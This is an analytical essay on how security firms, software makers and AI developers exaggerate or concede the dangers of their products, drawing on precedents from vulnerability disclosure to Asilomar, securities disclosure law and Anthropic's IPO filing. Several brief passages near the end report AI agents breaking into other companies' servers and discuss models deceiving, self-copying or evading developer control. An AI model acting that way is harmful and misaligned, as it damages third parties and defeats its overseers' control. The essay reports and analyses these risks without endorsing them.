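A false alarm that makes people more careful can still do harm by sending their money and effort to the wrong place. In *FUD*, Florêncio, Herley and Shostack use the term only for alarming claims that nobody could prove false. Their examples include exact figures for undefined quantities and loss estimates that cannot be traced to an accountable source. Even an accurate count of new malicious programs does not show how many computers they infected.

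They argue that exaggeration distorts spending because people exaggerate some threats more than others. Suppose one type of attack really costs businesses $100 million a year and another costs $5 million. If sellers inflate the first figure tenfold and the second a thousandfold, the published losses are $1 billion and $5 billion. A manager who trusts those figures will spend most of the budget on the smaller problem.

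Bad figures also discourage research. Careful measurement is expensive, and a researcher who does it gets little credit if everybody thinks they already know the answer. The essay's example is the rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. Once organisations had accepted this as good practice, few people tested whether it reduced harm. Almost every organisation followed the rule, so researchers had few without it to use as a comparison.

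Peter Reuter, a policy researcher who studied drug and crime statistics, argued that inflated numbers spread when one group wants them high and no group wants them low or accurate. Florêncio and colleagues adopt his explanation. Software makers such as Microsoft, where all three authors worked, gain when customers think their own products have few flaws, but gain little by proving that internet crime as a whole costs less than people believe. They therefore had reason to dispute reports about their own software but little reason to dispute the large totals for internet crime.

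Ian Levy, technical director of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar complaint at a security conference in February 2017. He said that security companies with a strong incentive to exaggerate were defining how the public saw the problem, and that they portrayed hackers as so brilliant that only the company's own product, a "magic amulet", could stop them, according to the BBC's *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'* (2017). His counterexample was an attack on a British telecoms company, TalkTalk, that had used a technique older than the teenager suspected of carrying it out. TalkTalk had called the attack "significant and sustained", according to SecurityWeek's *Fighting Cyber Security FUD and Hype*. Victims also have a reason to make attackers sound formidable, because it makes their own defences look less careless.

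Levy also had something to promote, since he was urging businesses to follow his agency's advice. But people in the industry conceded much of his point. HuffPost's *Security Witchcraft And Voodoo* (2017), a reply to him, accepted that exaggerated marketing was damaging the industry and confusing businesses. The security researcher David Harley described to SecurityWeek the simple trick of counting attempted attacks and leaving out how many succeeded. In his example, attackers target ten million systems and succeed against 0.001% of them, or 100.

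### The fight over publishing flaws

Software makers and security researchers clashed most directly over who could publish a vulnerability, and when. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recounts this history in *Crypto-Gram* (2001). At first, people who found a flaw told the maker privately. From 1988 they could also report it to CERT, a clearing house that checked the flaw, alerted the maker and published the details only once a fix existed. Makers therefore had no deadline, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some companies threatened researchers who wanted to publish what they found.

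Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure. They published the details of security flaws, often with a working demonstration, where anyone could read them, including attackers. Schneier thought the demonstration was essential because a software maker could deny a vague report and dismiss a scientific description as theoretical. He accused Microsoft of doing both.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Five worms, programs that spread by themselves across networks, had caused billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. All five used flaws for which somebody had published such instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. He argued that administrators don't need to know how to exploit a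 flaw in order to patch it, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He accepted that researchers should announce a flaw, its effects and the remedy once the maker had a patch ready.

Culp's facts also weaken Hellqvist's claim that publicity made people install patches. Software makers had released fixes for all the flaws the worms exploited before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year earlier, but few users had installed them.

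Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and that makers should get a few weeks' notice, but he disagreed about who was to blame. Culp had compared researchers to people who shout "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there really was a fire, because the flaw existed whether or not anyone published it. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want less publicity. The research firm Gartner had just advised customers to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, and eWeek's *Redmond Should Stop Playing the Blame Game* observed that for a software company it is often cheaper in the short run to "spin" a problem than to fix it.

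Security companies had mixed motives too. Schneier, who ran one, was tired of firms that published flaws to push their own products, though he added that a selfish motive does not make the information false. Enderle (2004), in *How Security Firms Exploit Us*, sympathised with software makers. They annoyed customers if they patched too often, but if they waited, a security firm could announce that they had known about a flaw and done nothing. He also repeated a rumour that some security firms wrote viruses, but gave no evidence.

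Later research supported part of each side's case. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes a study in which Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made companies release fixes faster. Attacks increased, as Culp would have predicted, but reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and another study found that different people tend to discover the same flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system.

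Both sides were moving towards a compromise by 2001. CERT gave software makers 45 days before it published a flaw, and Microsoft proposed a 30-day secrecy period.

### Microsoft enters the security business

On 15 January 2002, three months after Culp's essay, Bill Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo entitled "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". This reversed the priorities that Anderson had called rational. Worms had raised λ in Telang and Wattal's formula by making insecure software expensive for Microsoft itself, since customers were now being told to stop using its web server.

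The Register (2002), which printed the memo, was doubtful. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example of the new approach, and the site replied that the change had taken years of public humiliation. Still, Microsoft planned to have about 7,000 programmers stop developing software that February for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. Schneier and Adam Shostack, who later co-wrote the essay on FUD as a Microsoft employee, advised people to judge the company by what it did, in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002). Barely a month after the memo, somebody found a security flaw in one of Microsoft's new programming tools.

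Microsoft went further on 10 June 2003, when it announced that it was buying the antivirus technology of GeCAD, a small Romanian firm (Microsoft, 2003). Mike Nash, who ran its security business, said Microsoft was responding to customers who wanted it to take more responsibility for protecting its software. *Microsoft Buys Antivirus Vendor* (Bekker, 2003) reports that he also reassured the big antivirus companies, which were Microsoft's partners. But shares in Network Associates, which then owned the McAfee products, fell 1.3% on a day when the Nasdaq rose 1.5%, according to CNN/Money (2003).

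Microsoft had a good argument for the purchase. Many users never installed antivirus software or let it go out of date, and Microsoft believed it could do better than existing vendors at persuading them to install and update it, according to *Antivirus Expertise Acquired* (Cherry, 2003). In 2005 it also bought Sybari, a company that protected email servers. In 2006 it began selling Windows Live OneCare, a subscription that included antivirus protection for Windows. Microsoft was now both making the operating system and charging for protecting it, a double role that some AI developers have since taken on.

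One complaint was that Microsoft was hurting competition. It planned to discontinue the antivirus program it had acquired with GeCAD, whose main customers ran the program on Linux, a free rival to Windows. The Mac Observer's *Microsoft Acquires Linux Company, Then Discontinues Its Popular Linux Antivirus Product* (2003) described this as the behaviour of an unreformed monopolist. Critics of OneCare saw a conflict of interest, because Microsoft would earn money from weaknesses in its own system and might be slower to fix them. Deliberate neglect would have been bad business, since Windows earned far more than a security subscription could. The more realistic worry was that managers would charge extra for protection that customers had reason to expect in Windows itself. In 2009 Microsoft replaced OneCare with a free antivirus program, which answered the charge that it profited from its own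 flaws. But security vendors now had to compete with a free product from the company that controlled Windows.

### How far the two camps were opposed

The contrast between reassuring software makers and alarming security vendors holds best for flaws in particular products before about 2002. Makers then had strong reasons to keep such flaws quiet, and Schneier's account of threats and denials suggests that many did. The contrast holds much less well for danger in general, which makers readily discussed when it sent customers towards their own products. In March 1992, days after the Michelangelo scare, Microsoft warned that people who bought counterfeit copies of its software risked getting computer viruses. Fifteen years later, Gates claimed that security experts broke into Apple's Mac "every single day", while Apple advertised that there were 114,000 viruses for PCs. The Register's *The Fear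 biz is the computer security biz* found Apple's use of fear the more accurate of the two.

Rapoza (2003) wrote in *Freedom From Fear* that the best security vendors were restrained in what they announced, because exaggeration helped neither them nor their customers. They rarely criticised other vendors in public, since it would have looked like bickering between competitors, so exaggerated claims went mostly unchallenged by the companies best able to correct them.

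Security vendors also make software, and their software has flaws. Telang and Wattal describe a security company that published a vulnerability in its rival Check Point's firewall on the day Check Point usually held its annual conference for US investors.

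## Have makers warned about their own technology before?

General Electric told Congress in the 1950s that a reactor accident could ruin any company, so AI developers are not the first makers to admit that their technology could cause a disaster. Physicists, biologists, a cigarette company and the co-founder of a large computer firm have also spoken about the dangers of their own work. Some of them had nothing to sell, and one group paused its work.

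### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists in Chicago who were helping to build the bomb for the Manhattan Project sent the US government a secret report about it. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years. British scientists already knew the basic facts, Soviet physicists could work out the rest, and no country could control the world's uranium supply. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

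The committee therefore advised against a surprise attack on Japan, whether or not countries could later agree to control the weapon. Any agreement would depend on trust, which a surprise attack would destroy, so the committee preferred to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked. In that case, the committee thought the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible and use the time to extend its lead.

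In the second half of this argument, Franck and his colleagues assumed that the work would go on. They wanted public support for developing the field further and controls that left peaceful nuclear research as much freedom as safety allowed. They had a professional stake in the field, though not a commercial one.

Their forecasts were only partly right. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But they thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT was ten years away, and the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

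A panel of senior project scientists, including Compton, rejected the idea of a demonstration. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and no special competence in politics.

In July 1945, Leo Szilard, the Chicago laboratory's chief physicist, and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, but they did not ask anyone to stop building bombs. Szilard came closest to owning the technology, since he had patented a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later shared a reactor patent with Enrico Fermi, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the US government was the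 bomb's only customer and already controlled it.

Both groups said they had supported the work because they feared a German bomb. AI developers now make a similar argument, that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so careful developers should be among those who build it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project went on. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told doubtful physicists that it should continue so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who retells this history in an essay for Wired (2000), thought the project more likely continued because of momentum, as the first test was so close.

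Joy also writes that the physicists had worried a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world this way at three in a million. He gives no source for that figure, and adds that the physicist Edward Teller later ruled the danger out entirely. The scientists discussed the risk in secret, whereas AI executives now give their odds of catastrophe in interviews.

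The warnings did not prevent the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Military censors inked out parts of the Franck Report. Officials later listed the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate.

The idea of international control reached the government in 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped write, proposed that countries hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. The American negotiator Bernard Baruch added sanctions and took his version to the United Nations that June, but it was never adopted. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The scientists' campaign outlasted the plan. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck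 Report (1945-1946)*, places the Franck Report in the "pre-history" of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that has carried the Doomsday Clock, an estimate of nuclear danger, since 1947.

### The biologists who paused

Biologists went further in the 1970s and stopped some of their own experiments. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to test whether a laboratory strain of *E. coli* would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg dropped the experiment in early 1972 after microbiologists urged him to, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

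Later that year Andrew Lewis, a scientist at a US government institute, began receiving requests for a hybrid virus he had made. Scientists normally share such material once they have published their results. Lewis wanted to send it only to people who understood the risk and had safe laboratories, and his superiors agreed. Some AI developers now use the same reasoning for a restricted release, giving a model only to selected users because they judge it too dangerous for everyone else.

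In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, so the new DNA might spread among people and animals. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

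They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had already put new combinations of antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria. The pause therefore made their warning more credible, because people who didn't believe it would have had little reason to give up such work. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

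In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and filtered or burned the exhaust air. For riskier work they also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

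Researchers were still not to copy toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or to grow more than ten litres of culture that might make a harmful product. The organisers wanted the rules to start strict and change with the evidence. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years.

Several circumstances made this restraint easier. The technique had no practical use yet, so nobody lost sales. The scientists could name a few experiments to avoid and continue the rest of their work. Since everyone stopped, nobody lost a discovery to a rival. These circumstances did not last long, because Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

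Critics objected that scientists had set the terms of their own oversight. According to Peterson, radical groups such as Science for the People were already arguing in the early 1970s that the public should help decide which research went ahead. Reformers wanted open discussion but thought scientists should take the lead because they had the expertise to weigh risks and benefits. Asilomar was much closer to the reformers' view. The scientists who would have to follow the rules drafted them, and they sorted experiments by how dangerous it would be if an organism escaped. That approach offered little protection against someone who set out to make a weapon, and little help in deciding whether people should alter genes at all.

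The reformers' appeal to expertise was also weaker than it sounds. Norman Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that most of the early researchers had "very little microbiological training" and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Berg learned of the danger from specialists in another field. To their credit, the scientists had asked a government agency to oversee the work before anything went wrong, and their precautions applied to their own laboratories.

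### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

For decades, Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, joined the rest of the industry in denying the dangers of smoking. In 1997, after heavy losses in court, it told a Senate committee that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. Ten years later it was lobbying for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate its products. Mike Szymanczyk, the head of Philip Morris USA, wrote that "there is no safe cigarette" and supported a bill for FDA regulation in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *The Need for FDA Regulation of Tobacco* (2007).

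President Obama signed a successor to that bill in June 2009. The law required larger health warnings, restricted advertising and banned most flavours, though not menthol. The FDA could order companies to reduce or remove harmful ingredients, but it could not ban tobacco products or cut nicotine to zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. Companies needed the agency's approval for a new product unless it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

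Rivals complained that these rules would lock in Philip Morris's market lead. It had about 51% of US sales, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, about 28% (Higgins, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*, 2009). Smaller companies gain customers by advertising or launching new products, and the law made both harder. A Reynolds spokesman called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades (Convenience Store News, *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*). Reynolds and another rival, Lorillard, later sued to overturn parts of the law, but Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, stayed out of the case (Claims Journal, *Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law*, 2009).

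Szymanczyk denied that any company would gain an advantage, pointing out that some brands had increased their market share after a 1998 legal settlement restricted billboard advertising. His example shows that market shares can still change under such limits, but not that the limits affect every company equally. Reynolds had an obvious interest too, since it also sold cigarettes and wanted fewer rules.

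Some health researchers shared the rivals' suspicion. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that even a perfect law would help the market leader by preserving the status quo. They cited internal documents showing that Philip Morris had planned for FDA regulation for well over a decade. In 1996 it began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation as a responsible company. A 1998 company legal paper proposed that the government be responsible for informing smokers of the inherent risks. Glantz and colleagues thought this would help shift liability away from the company.

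Regulation could also make cigarettes seem safer. In the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF (2005). To prevent this, Congress barred companies from telling consumers anything that implied FDA endorsement.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the law, but a spokesman conceded to Higgins that the law might strengthen Philip Morris. He said that shrinking the whole market mattered more than any one company's share of it. The law could both shrink the market and strengthen Philip Morris, so it isn't a clear case of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

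Philip Morris is the clearest earlier example of a company that called its own product dangerous, asked for regulation and kept selling it. But doctors had linked smoking to cancer decades earlier, so by 2007 the company was conceding a danger its customers had already heard about, more than warning them of it.

### Bill Joy's essay

Joy's essay warned of harm that had not yet happened. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and he argued in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules) could end the human species. He feared that all three might produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and large factories, but he thought knowledge alone might be enough for these technologies.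 He proposed that people give up some kinds of research, which he called "relinquishment", with inspections to check that they had.

Markoff (2000) reported that such warnings usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, probably because change frightened them. In early March, shortly before his *Wired* essay came out, Joy had written a more optimistic cover story for *Fortune*. He said the *Fortune* article covered the computer industry's short-term prospects, while the *Wired* essay was about the long term. AI executives now make a similar distinction when they sell today's models and warn about later ones.

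Joy admitted that his software might help other people build machines that could replace humanity, though Sun did not sell intelligent robots itself, and he felt "very uncomfortable" about this. He carried on because he believed that more reliable software made the world safer, and said he would have to stop if he came to believe the opposite. The essay caused a stir, but companies did not give up the research. Joy had told Markoff that he doubted anyone could restrain commercial development. He also wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers", which many critics of AI developers would now dispute.

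### How AI differs from these cases

| Case | Who warned | Selling the technology? | Before most of the harm? | Did they stop? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Project employees, in secret | No | Yes | No | The US used the bomb; a plan for international control failed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Academic researchers | No | Yes | Yes, for some experiments | Safety rules, later relaxed |
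| Cigarettes, 1997–2009 | The company | Yes | No | No | A law that rivals said protected the market leader |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | A company's co-founder | Not the technologies he feared most | Yes | No | Public debate, but no agreed limits |
| AI, since 2023 | Company heads, employees and academics | Yes | Yes, for the catastrophes they describe | No lasting halt | Some safety commitments and calls for legislation |

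Almost every feature of the AI case has appeared before. Insiders warned of mass destruction in 1945 and of human extinction in 2000, and a company asked Congress to regulate its deadly product in 2007. But none of these earlier cases involved companies warning of a global catastrophe in advance while selling the technology and expanding rapidly. General Electric comes close, because it warned before any accident and hoped to sell reactors, but a reactor accident would have been a regional disaster, not a global one.

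These conditions matter because each makes the warning harder to judge, although any event looks unprecedented if one lists enough conditions. The atomic scientists had no customers to attract. The biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, which was good evidence that they meant what they said. Philip Morris was still selling cigarettes, but anyone could check its statements against decades of medical research. An AI developer that warns of a future catastrophe has customers and investors to impress, and there is no comparable record of past harm against which to check its warning. It can still make sacrifices for its beliefs, as Anthropic may have done when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the work.

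AI executives also have more power than most of the people who warned before them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety compared the 2023 extinction statement to the atomic scientists' warnings and quoted Oppenheimer: "We knew the world would not be the same." But the physicists of 1945 could only petition the government, which owned the bomb and would decide how to use it. The head of an AI company can delay or cancel a model, though a competitor may then build a similar one. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff had this difference in mind when he wrote that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", as quoted in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

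## Which AI developers warn, about what, and where does the law require it?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction, and Elon Musk warned of it for years before founding xAI in 2023. Most other heads of large AI companies have dismissed the idea or avoided it. Their companies' admissions about AI are easier to find in documents written for regulators and investors than in speeches.

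### Who warned and who did not

Even the executives who warn about AI have not done so consistently. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labour market. Two years later he called a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

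Dario Amodei's emphasis shifted in a similar way. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

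AI executives talked less about danger in 2024, during a fight over a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and executives may have been quieter because a law was close. But in 2026 Altman and Amodei warned loudly and asked for a law at the same time. By then AI agents had broken into other companies' servers, so these incidents may explain the change as well as politics does.

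Leaders of four other large companies were mostly dismissive up to late 2024. Some of them have since moved a little.

| Company | Up to late 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical" | In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" |
| Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI | In 2023 Jensen Huang said AI was no different from how microwaves work | In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that "doomer" stories had done damage |
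| Amazon | In 2018 Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped"; Andy Jassy's 2024 letter to shareholders did not mention extinction | In February 2025 Amazon published a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Microsoft | In 2023 Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, though his chief technology officer signed the extinction statement | In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, head of its AI division, said it would stop developing a system that might run away from it |

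By April 2024, Zuckerberg was more careful. He said that nothing the industry was working on for the next year was close to an existential risk, which left open whether later models might be. Huang was not entirely consistent either. Around the time of his microwave remark, he told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

These companies disagree most about loss of control. Almost all of them accept that criminals or hostile states could misuse AI, which is easier to admit because the blame would fall mainly on someone else. Similar vocabulary can hide the disagreement. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has called AI an "existential risk", but he defined the term as very many people being harmed or killed, and he worries mainly about misuse. He also wants the United States to race China to build more powerful systems.

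### What large companies admit in writing

Speeches are a poor basis for comparing companies, because journalists ask some executives about extinction and never ask others. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, compares documents instead. It covers the 100 listed companies with the highest market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In the estimates for all 1,000, each randomly drawn company counts nine times because it represents nine of the 900 companies in that range.

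The researchers gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms connected with AI. A language model labelled each matching passage with any of 24 risks that the company recognised as real or relevant. Human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with people about whether a risk was present more closely than the people agreed with one another. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to invite corrections, and 16 replied.

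An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54 to 70%), compared with 32% of the largest 100. The sample includes steelmakers, gold miners and two Chinese distillers, so the 62% applies to big companies in general and is weak evidence about AI developers. Many of the companies that did acknowledge a risk were referring to other people's AI. PepsiCo counted as acknowledging the risk of weapons and cyberattacks because it told investors that hackers might use AI to write better malware.

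Saeri and colleagues classed 13 of the largest 100 companies as developers of general-purpose AI. They compared the risks these companies acknowledged with the views of 272 experts, who had estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The experts had also scored, from 1 to 5, how responsible developers were for dealing with each risk.

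| Risk | Developers acknowledging it, out of 13 | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Developers' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 (85%) | 39% | 4.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 8 (62%) | 50% | 4.8 |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4 (31%) | 54% | 4.9 |
| Misalignment | 2 (15%) | 39% | 4.9 |
| Companies or states racing at the expense of safety | 0 | 53% | 4.8 |
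| Concentration of power | 0 | 50% | 4.2 |

Eleven developers acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The experts' judgement can't explain this difference, because they thought the two equally likely to do severe harm and held developers slightly more responsible for misalignment. The difference is probably due to familiarity. Biased hiring and lending are illegal in many countries, whether a person or a machine makes the decision, so company lawyers already know the subject.

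This pattern is the reverse of what Altman and Amodei do. It only appears to contradict the expectation that companies will be most guarded about present harms, because the admissions are general. Nvidia told investors that its AI products may "reflect unintended bias", a much weaker admission than saying that a particular product had wronged a particular person.

The percentages for developers also come from only 13 companies, so one company more or less changes them by about eight points. The 13 include Apple, Samsung, AMD, Salesforce and China Mobile, and the researchers assigned general-purpose AI as the main role only to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI were absent because they had no listed shares. The researchers also left out model cards, the reports that developers publish with each new model, where one would expect to read about tests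 for misalignment. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been in the sample and had acknowledged misalignment, as they surely would have, the figure would have been four out of 15, or 27%.

The study shows that very large listed companies can develop general-purpose AI and publish hundreds of pages a year without mentioning that the technology might escape their control. Only one of the 200 companies, the Dutch publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged the danger of an AI race. It wrote that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners".

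### What US law requires a company to tell investors

Before a company can offer shares to the American public, it has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. SEC rules require the registration document to include a "risk factors" section, which describes the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. Listed companies update this section in their annual reports.

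A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing the whole company can therefore be material even if a 50% chance of a small fine is not.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company if its registration document misstated a material fact or omitted one that it needed, such as a material risk. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If an investor pays $80 for a share in the offering and the price falls to $50 when a concealed problem comes out, the investor can claim up to $30, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall. Directors, the officers who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can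 also be liable, though they have a defence if they investigated properly.

Warnings give companies some legal protection, because US courts generally hold that an optimistic forecast doesn't mislead investors if specific warnings accompany it. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies stronger protection for their forecasts, but excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company preparing an IPO therefore has particular reason to make its warnings thorough.

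Vague warnings help much less, and a warning can mislead. If a company says a security failure "could" occur when one already has, investors may conclude that it hasn't. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim of this kind against Alphabet, which had found a privacy flaw in its social network but not updated its risk factors.

A company can lose a great deal of money by omitting a real danger but almost nothing by listing one that never materialises, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. The SEC tried to discourage this in 2020 by requiring a short summary when the risk factors run past 15 pages, but long sections remain common. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee found that companies' disclosures about AI were "uneven and inconsistent".

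### Laws that make developers publish

Securities law protects investors, so it covers harm to the public only where that harm would also hurt the company. California went further with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model above that computing threshold.

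The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A large developer therefore has to address loss of control even if its chief executive finds it far-fetched. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could in principle be penalized for false reassurance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

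New York passed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it does not require them to publish the assessments. Developers can commit to more openness by signing a voluntary code, which Meta refused to do in July 2025.

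California's developers also have to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but Saeri and colleagues point out that those reports are not public. Outsiders can read how a company plans to handle a catastrophe but may not learn about a near miss unless the company discloses it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its Form S-1, the document that companies file with the SEC before an IPO. Its risk factors were unlike any that reporters could remember. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic kept revising the document, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The wording discussed here comes from the October version and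 an earlier draft.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the length of Anthropic's risk factors at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Length is a limited guide to how dangerous a technology is. Meta's figure dates from its 2012 IPO, when it was a social network called Facebook. The risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words, though hardly anyone expects quantum computers to threaten human survival. Much of Anthropic's section also covers ordinary business problems, including reliance on a few customers for a large share of revenue, local opposition to data centres, and commitments to spend about $750 billion on computing.

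Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others. The concerns were that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators did not apply appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. In the same sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic singled out systems that people misuse, copy, turn into weapons or allow to act with great autonomy.

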